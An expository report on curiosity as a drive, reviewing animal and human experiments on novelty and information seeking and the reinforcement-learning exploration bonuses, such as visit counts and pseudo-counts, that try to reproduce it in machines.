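# Curiosity in brains and in AI: how the drive carries over and what it could lead to

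## What curiosity is and what it would mean to carry it into AI

Curiosity is the desire to find something out whether or not the knowledge brings any reward. *Motivated Cognition* (Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2017) describes an experiment that showed this desire in monkeys. On each trial, a monkey had an even chance of a large or a small reward, and nothing it did could change the odds. Before the reward came, it had to look at one of two images. One turned into a pattern that reliably showed which reward was coming, and the other into a pattern that was only randomly related to the reward. The monkeys came to choose the informative image consistently, and in a later experiment they chose it even when it brought slightly less juice.

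Researchers call knowledge of this sort noninstrumental information, meaning that nobody can use it to change any outcome. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, volunteers generally wanted to learn an outcome even though knowing it had no practical use, and their interest fell steeply as the price rose. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* reports that a range of mammals and birds also choose to get such information, sometimes at considerable sacrifice.

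One explanation is that these animals have a drive for information. A drive is a built-in motivation that makes some outcomes rewarding in themselves, before the animal learns what they lead to. Hunger is the standard example. The rival explanation is that animals learn to like exploring because it has often led to food. The psychologist Clark Hull held a view like this in the 1940s and 1950s. He thought that drives arise from bodily needs, and that animals seek other things only because they associate them with meeting those needs.

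*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) reviews the evidence that turned most psychologists against Hull's view of exploration. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces rather than eat, and they will cross electrified grids to get there. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. These findings show that animals are strongly motivated to explore, but an association with food could in principle explain them. Two other facts are harder to explain this way. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to associate exploring with being fed. And a reward learned by association fades unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without that pairing.

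The psychologist Robert White disputed the word "drive" in 1959. He argued that exploration meets no bodily need and has no climax comparable to eating when hungry. Animals also seek out novelty, which should increase an exploratory drive rather than reduce it. His objection counts against Hull's definition of a drive as a deficit, but not against the broader definition above.

A creature can also want information as a means to another goal. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, give the example of paying a small sum to learn how a gamble will turn out before deciding whether to take it. The payment is worthwhile if the information leads to a better bet. This benefit is called the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do at its existing goals if it learns something before acting. Golman and Loewenstein likewise distinguish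 the usefulness of information for decisions from curiosity, which they treat as a wish to fill a gap in one's knowledge when no decision depends on it.

Wanting knowledge as an end and wanting it as a means can look identical from the outside. Kidd and Hayden point out that a monkey working for a view of its surroundings may expect the view to be useful, or natural selection may have favored a general habit of collecting information. They settle for defining curiosity loosely as a drive state for information, which covers all of these cases. This looseness is a problem for questions about AI because it doesn't distinguish an agent that wants knowledge as an end, and so always has a reason to keep looking, from one that wants it as a means and has no reason to continue once its other goals are secure.

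### Learning from reward

Most attempts to build curiosity into machines use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves through trial and error. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* gives a simple example, a maze on a grid of six squares by nine with some squares blocked off. The agent's *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. After each move it receives a number, the *reward*, which here is 1 for entering the goal square and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by changing that rule to get more reward.

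The agent has to care about later rewards as well as the next one, so it maximizes a sum over the future, which Barto calls the expected return. Usually later rewards count for less, and this is *discounting*:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 0.39 now. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. Under the best policy, it equals the reward for the next move plus γ times the value of the square the move leads to. The square beside the goal is therefore worth 1, the square before that 0.9, and the next 0.81. The agent can find its way to the goal by moving toward higher values.

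The agent has to discover these values, which spread backward from the goal. Sutton found that a learner working by trial and error alone added only one step to its policy per trip, so halfway through the second trip it had learned only the final move. A learner that also rehearsed moves in its own model of the maze spread the values much faster, but even that learner has nothing to spread until it has reached the goal once.

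An agent that wanders at random will soon reach the goal in a maze of a few dozen squares, but random behavior can take far too long in longer tasks. For example, a locked box with food inside might have two buttons on the lid and open only after one particular sequence of 20 presses, with any wrong press resetting the lock. An agent that presses at random has about one chance in a million of getting a given run of 20 right, and it will need 2.1 million presses on average before it first sees the food. Each press added to the sequence doubles the wait. Until the box opens, every reward is zero, so the agent's value estimates stay at zero and give it no grounds for preferring one button to the other, which is known as the sparse-reward problem.

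Now suppose the agent also gets a small reward whenever it brings the lock to a position it has not seen before. If it can see the lock's position, remembers its earlier presses and always favors an untried one, it will open the box in at most 230 presses. Curiosity works especially well here because every new position is also a step toward the food. In a room full of irrelevant things to inspect, the same preference could waste a lot of time.

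The food is an *extrinsic reward*, a reward for an outcome in the world. The reward for a new lock position is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent itself generates from what it perceives, predicts or learns, regardless of the task's reward. An *exploration bonus* is an intrinsic reward that a designer adds to the extrinsic one to make an agent try unfamiliar things.

Barto doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between intrinsic and extrinsic. An animal's reward signal always comes from inside, since its nervous system makes food rewarding, and curiosity usually needs an outside object to set it off. He proposes a continuum from behavior like eating, which bears directly on survival and reproduction, to behavior like play, which affects them through a long and uncertain chain of causes. In support, he cites simulations by Singh and colleagues, who searched through many possible reward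 functions (rules that assign a reward to each situation). They scored each function by how well agents that learned from it did on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across several environments. A function that also rewarded behavior useful nearly everywhere, such as exploration, could score higher than one that rewarded only meeting basic needs. If real evolution worked like this, animals came to value curiosity for its own sake because it helped them reproduce.

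### What a curious agent could seek

To reward an agent for curiosity, a programmer needs a quantity to measure, and researchers have proposed several. The locked box can illustrate the main ones.

- **Novelty** is how rarely the agent has met something before: the box is novel at first sight and familiar by the hundredth.
- **Surprise** is how far an observation departs from what the agent predicted, as when a button that has always clicked rings a bell.
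- **Information gain** is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, so the first press to reveal that errors reset the lock yields a lot of it.
- **Learning progress** is the rate at which the agent's predictions or skills are improving, which is high while it is working out the sequence and zero once it has mastered it.
- **Empowerment** is how much the agent's actions can determine what it will later perceive, and it goes up if the open box turns out to hold a set of tools.

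An event can be novel without being surprising. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, show the difference with two sequences, which a lamp on the box could display. If the lamp repeatedly flashes green three times and then red, red is the rarer and so more novel color, but an agent that knows the pattern fully expects it. If the lamp flashes red at random a quarter of the time, red is just as rare but also surprising. An agent rewarded for surprise could watch the random lamp forever, even after it has learned the odds and has nothing left to learn.

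### From exploring rats to curious programs

Psychologists took an early interest in curiosity. Ivan Pavlov described a "What-is-it?" reflex that made dogs turn toward anything new. But Berlyne (1966) recalled in *Curiosity and Exploration* that exploration remained a side issue until about 1950. The first demonstrations of its strength then unsettled the prevailing theories of motivation. Barto recounts one in which Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys spent many hours learning to unlatch a mechanical puzzle without food or water as a reward. Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, a pull toward new sights and sounds, from epistemic curiosity, a wish for knowledge that he thought mainly human. He also separated the desire for a particular piece of information from the general appetite for stimulation that comes with boredom. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) recast curiosity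 as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains that this theory predicts the most curiosity at gaps of moderate size, because people who know almost nothing about a subject cannot tell what is missing.

By then computer scientists had already built simple curious agents. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a "world model", the part of a system that predicts what the environment will do next. His first design, from 1990, rewarded the agent whenever its model predicted wrongly. As the model improved, the reward would shrink and the agent would move on. But Schmidhuber recognized that the agent would get stuck wherever the environment was partly random, because the errors there would never stop. The 1991 design instead rewarded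 improvement in the reliability of the predictions. He tested it in an artificial world of 100 states, some predictable and some random. The model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent concentrated on the states where it could still learn.

Sutton's exploration bonus dates from the same period and had a more modest purpose. It made actions more attractive the longer the agent had left them untried. In one test, he let three learners settle into a long route through a maze and then, after 3,000 steps, opened a shortcut. Only the learner with the bonus found it. Before the shortcut opened, that learner had collected reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept leaving the good route to check other squares. Sutton noted that in a maze that never changed, it would eventually do worse than the same learner without the bonus.

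### The claim and the ways it could be true

This report tests the claim that curiosity is the human drive most readily carried into AI. One obvious reason to believe it is that a reinforcement learner works the same way wherever its reward comes from, and the agent already has the raw material for a curiosity reward, such as a record of past states or the errors of a predictive model. Schmidhuber simply added a curiosity reward to any external reward and ran the usual learning algorithm on the total. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-inspired AI, makes a related distinction between drives that a capable learner needs and drives that it could do without.

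Taken literally, though, the claim may fit hunger at least as well as curiosity. Barto notes that designers of artificial agents commonly monitor a variable such as power or fuel and reward the agent for relieving a shortage, which is simpler than any version of curiosity. The comparison with the social drives matters more. These drives concern other minds and include sympathy, guilt, loyalty and the wish for approval.

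"Carried into AI" is also ambiguous, and the evidence needed depends on the meaning. In the least demanding sense, the useful behavior carries over, so an AI system explores when exploring helps. This can happen with very little machinery. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches a new patch of ground locally for about 15 minutes and then switches to long, directed movements. Kidd and Hayden report that this strategy gains information as well as food and that a network of three neurons could plausibly produce it. An AI system could likewise explore because it receives a bonus for exploring, because it has worked out the value of information for its task, or because it imitates people who explored.

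A stronger meaning is that the *computation* carries over, so that the machine and the brain compute the same quantity and learn from it in the same way. Similar behavior is weak evidence for this, because an unfamiliar place tends to be novel, surprising and full of things to learn at the same time. Modirshanechi and colleagues observe that novelty and surprise rise and fall together in typical experiments, and only specially designed ones can separate them.

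In the most demanding sense, carrying curiosity into AI means building an agent that values knowledge for its own sake. One test, based on the monkeys' choice, is whether the agent will give up something else it wants in order to learn something it cannot use. An exploration bonus can produce an agent that passes, even if the designer only wanted a tool for finding reward, because the agent maximizes the sum of reward and bonus without treating one as the goal and the other as a means to it. Sutton's agent already gave up reward when it took detours. Sutton suggested that a further learning process could adjust the size of the bonus to how changeable the environment is. In a maze that never changed, this process would presumably shrink the bonus to nothing.

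## How brains respond to novelty and value information

Whether the computation behind curiosity carries over into machines depends on what brains compute. Neuroscientists know most about ordinary rewards such as juice, where brains and reinforcement learners seem to rely on the same quantity. This is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it predicted before. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, give a formula that amounts to this:

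δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here δ (delta) is the error and r is the reward just received. V(current) is the value of the state the learner is leaving, V(next) is the value of the state it is entering, and γ discounts the future as before. The learner then multiplies the error by the learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate. Diederen and Fletcher give the example of a person who expects £10 and receives £16. The error is £6, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the person will expect £13 next time.

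The same rule spreads value backward through Sutton's maze. With γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, an agent that enters the goal for the first time has an error of 1, because it predicted no reward. It then raises the value of the square beside the goal from 0 to 0.5. On the next trip, it gets an error of 0.45 when it reaches that square, before it receives any reward. Once the agent has learned the route, the errors are zero. For example, a move from a square worth 0.81 to one worth 0.9 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.

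Neurons that release the chemical dopamine appear to signal this error. Humans have only about 400,000 of them, mostly in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of their fibers end in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps an animal choose actions and learn from the results. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that these neurons fire a burst when a monkey gets juice it did not expect. Once the monkey has learned that a picture predicts the juice, they fire when the picture appears instead of when the juice arrives. If the juice then fails to come, their firing drops below its usual rate.

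All of this follows from the formula. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the expected value rises from 0 to 1 when the picture appears, so the error is +1. When the juice arrives on time, the reward of 1 offsets the fall in expected value from 1 to 0, so the error is 0. If no juice arrives, the expected value falls with no reward to offset it, so the error is −1.

In the formula, r can be any reward, not just food or drink, which suggests a way to test for curiosity. If the brain treats novelty or information as a reward, dopamine neurons should respond to it as they do to juice. They should fire when it comes unexpectedly or when a cue signals that it is coming, and hardly at all when it arrives as expected.

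### Novelty as a bonus

Dopamine neurons do respond to new things, in several species. According to Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, this puzzled researchers at first, because an animal cannot know whether an unfamiliar sight or smell will lead to anything good. The responses also fade as the new thing becomes familiar. In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that they are exploration bonuses, much like the one Sutton gave his maze learner. In the formula, this means adding a term b that starts high for an unfamiliar thing and shrinks with each encounter:

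δ = r + b + γV(next) − V(current)

Menegas and colleagues describe theories of this kind in terms of optimism. The brain gives an unfamiliar thing a high starting value and lowers it if nothing good follows. Optimism and a true bonus would both produce a burst at first sight and draw an animal toward new things. But a true bonus would make novelty rewarding in itself, whereas an optimistic animal is hoping for something else and should lose interest once it has learned that new things lead to nothing good.

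Human brain imaging provides some support for novelty as a reward. In *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues (2007) showed 15 adults five landscape photographs eight times each, then scanned their brains while they viewed these and new photographs. Before each photograph in the scanner, a colored square indicated whether it would be familiar or new, and this cue was right three times out of four. The midbrain region that contains the dopamine neurons was more active after a cue for a new photograph than after a cue for a familiar one. It was also more active when a new photograph was unexpected than when the cue had predicted it. Both effects match how the region responds to reward.

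This evidence is only suggestive. The sample was small, and the first statistical threshold was lenient. The scanner measures blood oxygen over seconds, and as Diederen and Fletcher point out, dopamine neurons make up only part of the two midbrain regions, so the signal may have come from other cells. The participants also took longer to classify new pictures than familiar ones, so the square that signaled novelty also signaled a slightly harder task.

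Menegas and colleagues recorded only from dopamine neurons in mice by giving these neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. They measured the glow through optical fibers in different parts of the striatum. The mice smelled odors that led to water, to nothing or, later, to a puff of air.

In the ventral (lower) striatum, the dopamine fibers behaved much as expected if they signal reward prediction error. They responded to water from the start but not to a new odor, even on its first presentation. In mice new to the task, the fibers took about two weeks of training to start responding to an odor that predicted water. But in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, a new odor set off a strong response at once, larger on the first day than the response to water. This response shrank over the first 30 presentations, and the decline was already clear after five.

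The tail therefore has the fading novelty response that a bonus would produce, but it doesn't otherwise behave like a reward center. Its dopamine fibers also responded to a quiet tone and to the air puff, which mice dislike. Their activity did not dip when expected water did not come. The response to a new odor also declined much less if the odor predicted an air puff than if it predicted nothing. This looks more like a signal that something may matter, whether good or bad. *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) had already reviewed evidence that dopamine neurons carry signals about alerting and unpleasant events as well as rewards. Such a signal could make an animal attend to a new thing without making it want to find more new things. Menegas and colleagues add that animals sometimes approach unfamiliar options and sometimes avoid them, which a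 simple bonus would not predict.

### Seeking novelty that never pays

Neuroscientists at Washington University in St. Louis tested whether four monkeys would act to get novelty, which neither of the experiments above did. On some trials, a familiar pattern appeared on one side of a screen, and when the monkey looked at it, another pattern took its place. Some familiar patterns always led to a pattern the monkey had never seen, and others always led to another familiar one. The monkey got the same amount of juice at the same time wherever it looked, and the new patterns gave it no information that could help it get more later.

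All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to new ones. Three of them also had a direct choice between novelty and familiarity, and all three preferred novelty. Optimism about getting extra juice is a poor explanation, because each monkey did the task in at least 26 recording sessions and had ample opportunity to learn that new patterns brought none.

The researchers traced the behavior to the zona incerta, a thin strip of cells beneath the thalamus with strong connections to a region that controls eye movements. Many of its neurons became more active just before the monkey looked at a pattern that would lead to something new. To test whether the behavior depended on this activity, they used a drug to silence the zona incerta on one side of the brain in two of the monkeys. The preference for novelty shrank when the monkeys looked toward the opposite side of the screen, which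 the silenced neurons mainly represented. It did not change significantly when they looked toward the other side, as it would have if the drug had caused a general loss of motivation.

The presumed dopamine neurons in the same task showed the usual reward prediction errors. Of 32 neurons, 16 distinguished unexpected juice from a signal that no juice was coming, but only two distinguished novelty from familiarity, about as many as would be expected by chance. The researchers also recorded from the lateral habenula, which inhibits dopamine neurons and becomes more active when outcomes are worse than expected. There, 87 of 158 neurons responded to the juice signals and 16 to novelty. In the zona incerta, by contrast, 24 of 103 neurons responded to novelty and 20 to juice.

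If dopamine neurons did not supply the prediction of novelty, the most likely source was a part of the temporal lobe that helps recognize and remember objects. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons in 17 other brain regions, and those in this part of the temporal lobe signaled upcoming novelty earlier than neurons in the zona incerta did.

These results do not rule out a role for dopamine. The sample of 32 neurons was small and may have missed cells like those that supply the tail of the striatum in mice. Dopamine may also have helped form the monkeys' habit of seeking novelty before the recordings began. Or dopamine neurons may respond to a new thing when it might lead to a reward and stop once the animal knows it will not, as optimism would predict. But the monkeys kept seeking novelty, so at least one form of curiosity seems able to work without a dopamine signal for novelty at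 the moment of action. The exploration bonus, by contrast, adds novelty and reward together.

### Wanting to know in advance

Information about a coming reward gives a different result. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) recorded from dopamine neurons while two monkeys made the kind of choice that Gottlieb and colleagues describe. The monkeys chose between two colored targets, only one of which led to advance information about whether they would get a large or small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely. One monkey chose the informative target about 80 percent of the time, and the other chose it almost always.

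Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a second version of the experiment in case the monkeys were using the information to prepare their mouths for a large drink and enjoy the water more. In this version, every trial ended with an informative cue, so the monkeys could choose only between learning early and learning late. They still preferred to learn early. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two colors, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

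The standard formula for reward prediction error does not explain this preference. If the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, each target is worth 0.5. An informative cue then produces an error of +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so its average error is zero, the same as for a meaningless cue. If only water counts as reward, a learner should have no preference between the targets, and its dopamine neurons should respond equally to both.

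The 47 presumed dopamine neurons tended to fire more when a target promised information than when it promised a meaningless cue. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information, and in the other monkey it was larger in sessions when that preference was stronger. All of these neurons also signaled the value of water, so the same cells responded to both kinds of benefit.

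*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2011 follow-up in which Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka gave monkeys three targets. The first always led to an informative cue, the second did so half the time, and the third never did. The monkeys strongly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Neurons in the lateral habenula responded differently to the same informative cue depending on whether the monkey was certain to see it or had only an even chance. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that these neurons signal both ordinary reward prediction errors and *information prediction errors*, the differences between the information an animal gets and the information it expected.

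A much larger experiment measured how much people and monkeys value information. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 565 people choose between pairs of offers. Each offer showed four stacks of one-cent coins, and the participant would win one stack at random from the chosen offer. The offer's color indicated whether the participant would find out which stack they had won. Participants were paid a lump sum after the experiment and knew that the information could not change the amount. Four monkeys did a similar task for juice.

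People chose the informative offer 69 percent of the time. On average they would give up one cent, or 17 percent of a typical offer's expected reward, to learn the outcome. One of the monkeys would give up 16 percent of its expected juice. Both species valued information more when the outcome was more uncertain and when the information came earlier. The researchers tested the effect of timing in three monkeys and in a separate group of 210 people.

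The human result is weaker than these averages suggest. People would pay 1.06 cents for information about an uncertain outcome, but they would also pay 0.72 cents when all four stacks were the same height and there was nothing to learn. Most of the payment was therefore for something other than resolving uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some participants wanted an extra visual cue or confirmation that the money would reach them. Uncertainty clearly increased the value of information for all four monkeys, but for only 12 percent of people when the researchers analyzed each person separately.

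People and monkeys in the experiment also seemed to value information according to how much was at stake, as well as how little they knew. For example, one offer might pay 0 or 10 coins with equal probability, and another might pay 0, 5 or 10 coins with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. Learning the outcome of the second offer yields more information (1.5 bits against 1), because that outcome is harder to guess. But the first offer's payoffs lie further from the average, with a standard deviation of 5 coins against about 3.5. For offers with these probabilities, both people and monkeys valued information more in the first case. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the computation, because an agent rewarded for the number of bits learned would value information more in the second case.

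Recordings from two of the monkeys showed where the brain might combine the value of information with the value of juice. In the pallidum, a region that sends signals to the habenula, some neurons tracked how informative an offer was and others tracked its juice. Many neurons in the lateral habenula tracked the offer's total value to the monkey, including both information and juice. In mice, too, the orbitofrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobe, represents the value of knowledge and the value of water differently. Brains may therefore work out the value of information separately and only later put it on a common scale with other rewards.

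When the researchers passed a weak current through the habenula during the second of two offers, the monkeys chose that offer less often, as if it contained 0.164 milliliters less juice for one monkey and 0.036 less for the other. This shows that the habenula influences choices that involve information, but not that it makes monkeys want information, because the current seemed to subtract a fixed amount of value from the whole offer.

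Habenula and dopamine neurons respond when a monkey expects information about a reward, but hardly at all when it expects a new pattern. This is probably because these neurons are known mainly for predicting reward. An informative cue lets the monkey predict how much juice it is about to get, while a new pattern unrelated to juice gives the neurons nothing to predict. If so, the information experiments are evidence about a special kind of curiosity, which concerns upcoming rewards, and we cannot assume that a monkey's interest in how a latch works depends on the same neurons.

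### Information or savoring?

Even the special kind may not be a desire for knowledge. People often enjoy looking forward to something good, such as a vacation, and economists call this pleasure savoring. Iigaya and colleagues propose that animals choose informative cues because good news makes the wait more enjoyable. In their model, the pleasure of anticipation at time t, for a reward R that arrives after a delay T, is:

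anticipation = R × e^(−ν(T − t))

The number ν (nu) sets how steeply the pleasure rises as the reward approaches. The value of a cue is the discounted value of the reward plus the discounted anticipation, which the model adds up over the whole wait and multiplies by a weight η (eta). The new idea is that this weight depends on the prediction error that the cue sets off:

η = η₀ + c|δ|

Here η₀ is the ordinary level of savoring and c is the strength of the boost. Unexpected good news therefore makes the wait more pleasant than good news the animal already expected.

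Suppose food is worth 1 to a pigeon and looking forward to it is worth another 1, so a certain meal is worth 2. Another option gives an even chance of food, with a cue that immediately shows the result. If the surprise of good news makes anticipation worth 4, the cue for food is worth 5 and the cue for no food is worth 0, which averages 2.5. The pigeon should then prefer this option to the certain meal, even though it provides half as much food on average.

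In experiments that Iigaya and colleagues review, some pigeons preferred an even chance of food with informative cues to a certainty of food, but only if the delay before the food was long enough. Some also pecked enthusiastically after the cue that food was coming, but much less after a cue for food that was certain from the start. The effect of delay is difficult to explain as a desire for information, because a cue conveys the same number of bits however long the wait. The model explains it easily, because a longer wait leaves more time to savor the prospect of food. In new experiments, Iigaya and colleagues found that people also preferred advance information more strongly when they had longer to wait.

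The model reproduces the monkeys' choices among the three targets and the habenula's responses to the cues without assigning any value to information. However, it has several adjustable parameters, which make it easier to fit to the data. It also predicts that the pigeons' preference will reverse again at very long delays. When Iigaya and colleagues wrote, nobody had clearly observed this except in answers to hypothetical questions. A later brain-imaging study, *The value of what's to come*, found a signal in the human prefrontal cortex that tracked anticipation during a wait. Activity in the dopaminergic midbrain matched changes in the expected total of anticipation and reward.

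*To know or not to know?* reviews the rival view, that animals find resolving uncertainty rewarding in itself. The 2024 experiment favors this view in one respect. Most of the people in it avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it, yet both species valued information more when outcomes were uncertain. This counts against some theories that trace the desire for advance information to the same overweighting of good outcomes that makes a gambler seek risk. The other main findings fit both accounts, because savoring also predicts that information will be worth more when it comes early and when the outcome could differ more from what the animal expects.

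The dispute affects what AI designers would be copying from animals. An animal that seeks information in order to savor good news has no reason to learn facts unrelated to its rewards, and it may prefer not to hear bad news. A machine built with the same mechanism would seek good news about its own rewards rather than knowledge in general.

### Curiosity at a price

Savoring does less to explain why people seek information that is likely to make them feel worse. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) scanned volunteers' brains during a game with a cartoon balloon. On each trial, the player chose how many times to pump the balloon, up to 12. More pumps earned more points, but if the number exceeded a hidden limit, which changed at random each trial, the balloon burst and the player won nothing. Afterward the player could ask to see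 the limit, but doing so meant waiting up to six seconds.

Players who looked at the limit after a win almost always learned that a few more pumps would have won them more. Seeing the limit could not help on later trials, because each limit was unrelated to the last. The 38 players in the analysis still asked to see it after 52 percent of their wins, compared with 40 percent of their losses. On a scale from −10 to 10 for how their mood had changed, they averaged −0.42 after looking and +0.47 after declining to look. The more points they had missed, the worse they felt.

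The players may have thought the information was useful, though. After seeing that they had missed a large gain, they tended to pump more on the next trial, as if they had learned something. Lau and colleagues suggest that some wanted to check whether they had chosen sensibly. In that case, the players paid for information they mistakenly hoped to use, which is not quite the same as wanting knowledge for its own sake.

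Lau and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments with similar results. In a 2021 experiment, people sought the same sort of information about a balloon's limit even though it brought regret. In a 2020 experiment, people accepted gambles that could end in an electric shock, both to satisfy their curiosity and to get food when hungry. In both cases, greater activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum, was associated with a greater tendency to accept the gamble. In the 2026 study, the caudate and the dopaminergic midbrain were again more active when players decided to look than when they declined. The nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum that responds to reward, showed no such difference at that moment.

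These findings link curiosity to the reward system even when the news isn't good. But they are correlations, and the balloon game was still about points players could have won. Caudate activity might also reflect the decision to spend time or take a risk, regardless of what the person hoped to gain.

### What dopamine contributes

*A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* (Vellani, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) tested dopamine's role directly by giving 116 people L-DOPA, a drug that the body converts into dopamine, and another 116 a placebo. The participants invested in a simulated stock market. On each of 200 trials they saw whether the market had risen or fallen, and they could then bid up to 99 pence to see the value of their own holdings or to avoid seeing it. They could not change their investments, so the information was of no use.

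People on L-DOPA bid for information about as often as the placebo group (on about 73 trials, compared with 71), and the amounts they offered did not differ significantly either, which suggests that dopamine does not simply increase curiosity. But the drug did change which news they wanted. The placebo group paid more for information when the market was rising than when it was falling, as expected if people savor good news. The L-DOPA group showed no clear preference of this kind, because its members also paid more to see larger losses. The two groups did not differ in their expectations about their holdings, so the drug had not just made people more hopeful.

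This was a fairly small effect from a single dose, and a pill cannot reproduce the brief bursts of dopamine that carry prediction errors. Still, in an experiment that Diederen and Fletcher describe, people who took L-DOPA had larger reward prediction error signals in the striatum and won more money than people who took a dopamine-blocking drug. L-DOPA can therefore strengthen reward learning, yet it leaves the overall demand for information unchanged, which counts against the idea that curiosity simply rises and falls with dopamine.

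Many dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, which is both the oldest and the best-established finding about dopamine in this area. Researchers once had to guess a neuron's type from its electrical activity, but *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes recordings in which they identified dopamine neurons by making them sensitive to light. There is also good evidence that presumed dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to the prospect of news about a reward, although they could be responding to the news itself or to the pleasure of anticipation. None of the monkey experiments tested whether the animals would stop seeking such news if their dopamine neurons were silenced.

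Only one experiment covered here reduced novelty seeking by silencing a brain region, and that region was the zona incerta. Dopamine does respond to new things, at least in the tail of the mouse striatum, but the response may alert the animal rather than reward it. So while Kakade and Dayan's novelty bonus is a workable way to make a machine curious, it is doubtful whether it describes the brain.

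## Rewarding the unfamiliar with visit counts and prediction errors

To give a machine a novelty bonus, a programmer needs a way to measure how familiar something is, and the simplest is to count visits. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyzed an agent that keeps a tally, n, of how many times it has taken each action in each state. When the agent estimates the value of an action, it adds a bonus:

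bonus = β / √n

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the agent favors unfamiliar actions. Suppose β is 1 and the agent is choosing between two rooms. Room A gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent has been there 100 times, so it scores 0.5 + 1/√100 = 0.6. Room B gave no reward on the agent's only visit, so it scores 0 + 1/√1 = 1.0, and the agent chooses B. If B still gives no reward, its score falls to 0.71 after the second visit, still above A's, and to 0.58 after the third, when the agent goes back to A.

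The bonus for A also shrinks with each visit. After 168 visits to A, B scores very slightly higher again, so the agent visits B once more. B's score is then 0.5, which A will always exceed, and the agent never returns to B. Its three visits to B have lost it 1.5 in reward.

The square root comes from the statistics of averages. An average of many observations is more reliable than an average of a few, but reliability improves slowly, and it takes four times as many observations to halve the likely error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true average lies within this distance of the observed one, except with some small probability p:

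margin of error = √(ln(2/p) / 2n)

If p is 5 percent, the margin is 1.36 after one visit, which rules out nothing. It falls to 0.14 after 100 visits and 0.07 after 400. The bonus shrinks at the same rate, so it roughly measures how much the agent could be underestimating an action. Strehl and Littman illustrate this with a player at a row of slot machines who always picks the one with the highest plausible payoff. That machine is close to the best if its range of plausible payoffs is narrow, and if the range is wide, the player learns something by trying it.

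Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, their agent acts almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. The proof does not establish when those exceptions will occur, because an agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its world. A bonus that shrinks faster than theirs loses the guarantee. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus proportional to 1/n explores too little. In the example, with this bonus the agent would return to A after its second visit to B, when its estimate of B could still be badly wrong.

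This bonus resembles the optimism that may explain dopamine responses to new things, except that it would lead the agent to enter room B a few times even if B could never give a reward.

### Counting images that never repeat

Counting visits works well in a maze of a few dozen squares but fails in a video game, where each state is an image. An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels, and a moving enemy or a change in the score creates a new image. As Bellemare and colleagues point out, almost every image therefore has a count of zero, so almost all of them look equally novel.

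Their solution is to estimate a count with a *density model*, a program that learns how probable each image is, given the images so far. A model that has processed many similar screens will give a new one a fairly high probability, even if that exact screen has never appeared. Let ρ (rho) be the probability that the model gives an image just before learning from it, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same image just after. If the model simply counted, an image that had appeared N times out of n would have ρ = N/n, and after one more appearance it would have ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

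pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if an image has appeared once in ten images, ρ is 1/10, and after another appearance ρ′ is 2/11. The top of the fraction is 1/10 × 9/11 = 9/110, and the bottom is 2/11 − 1/10 = 9/110. The pseudo-count is therefore 1, which is correct. If the probability had risen only from 0.1 to 0.101, the pseudo-count would have been about 90. On this measure, an image is familiar if the model has little left to learn from it.

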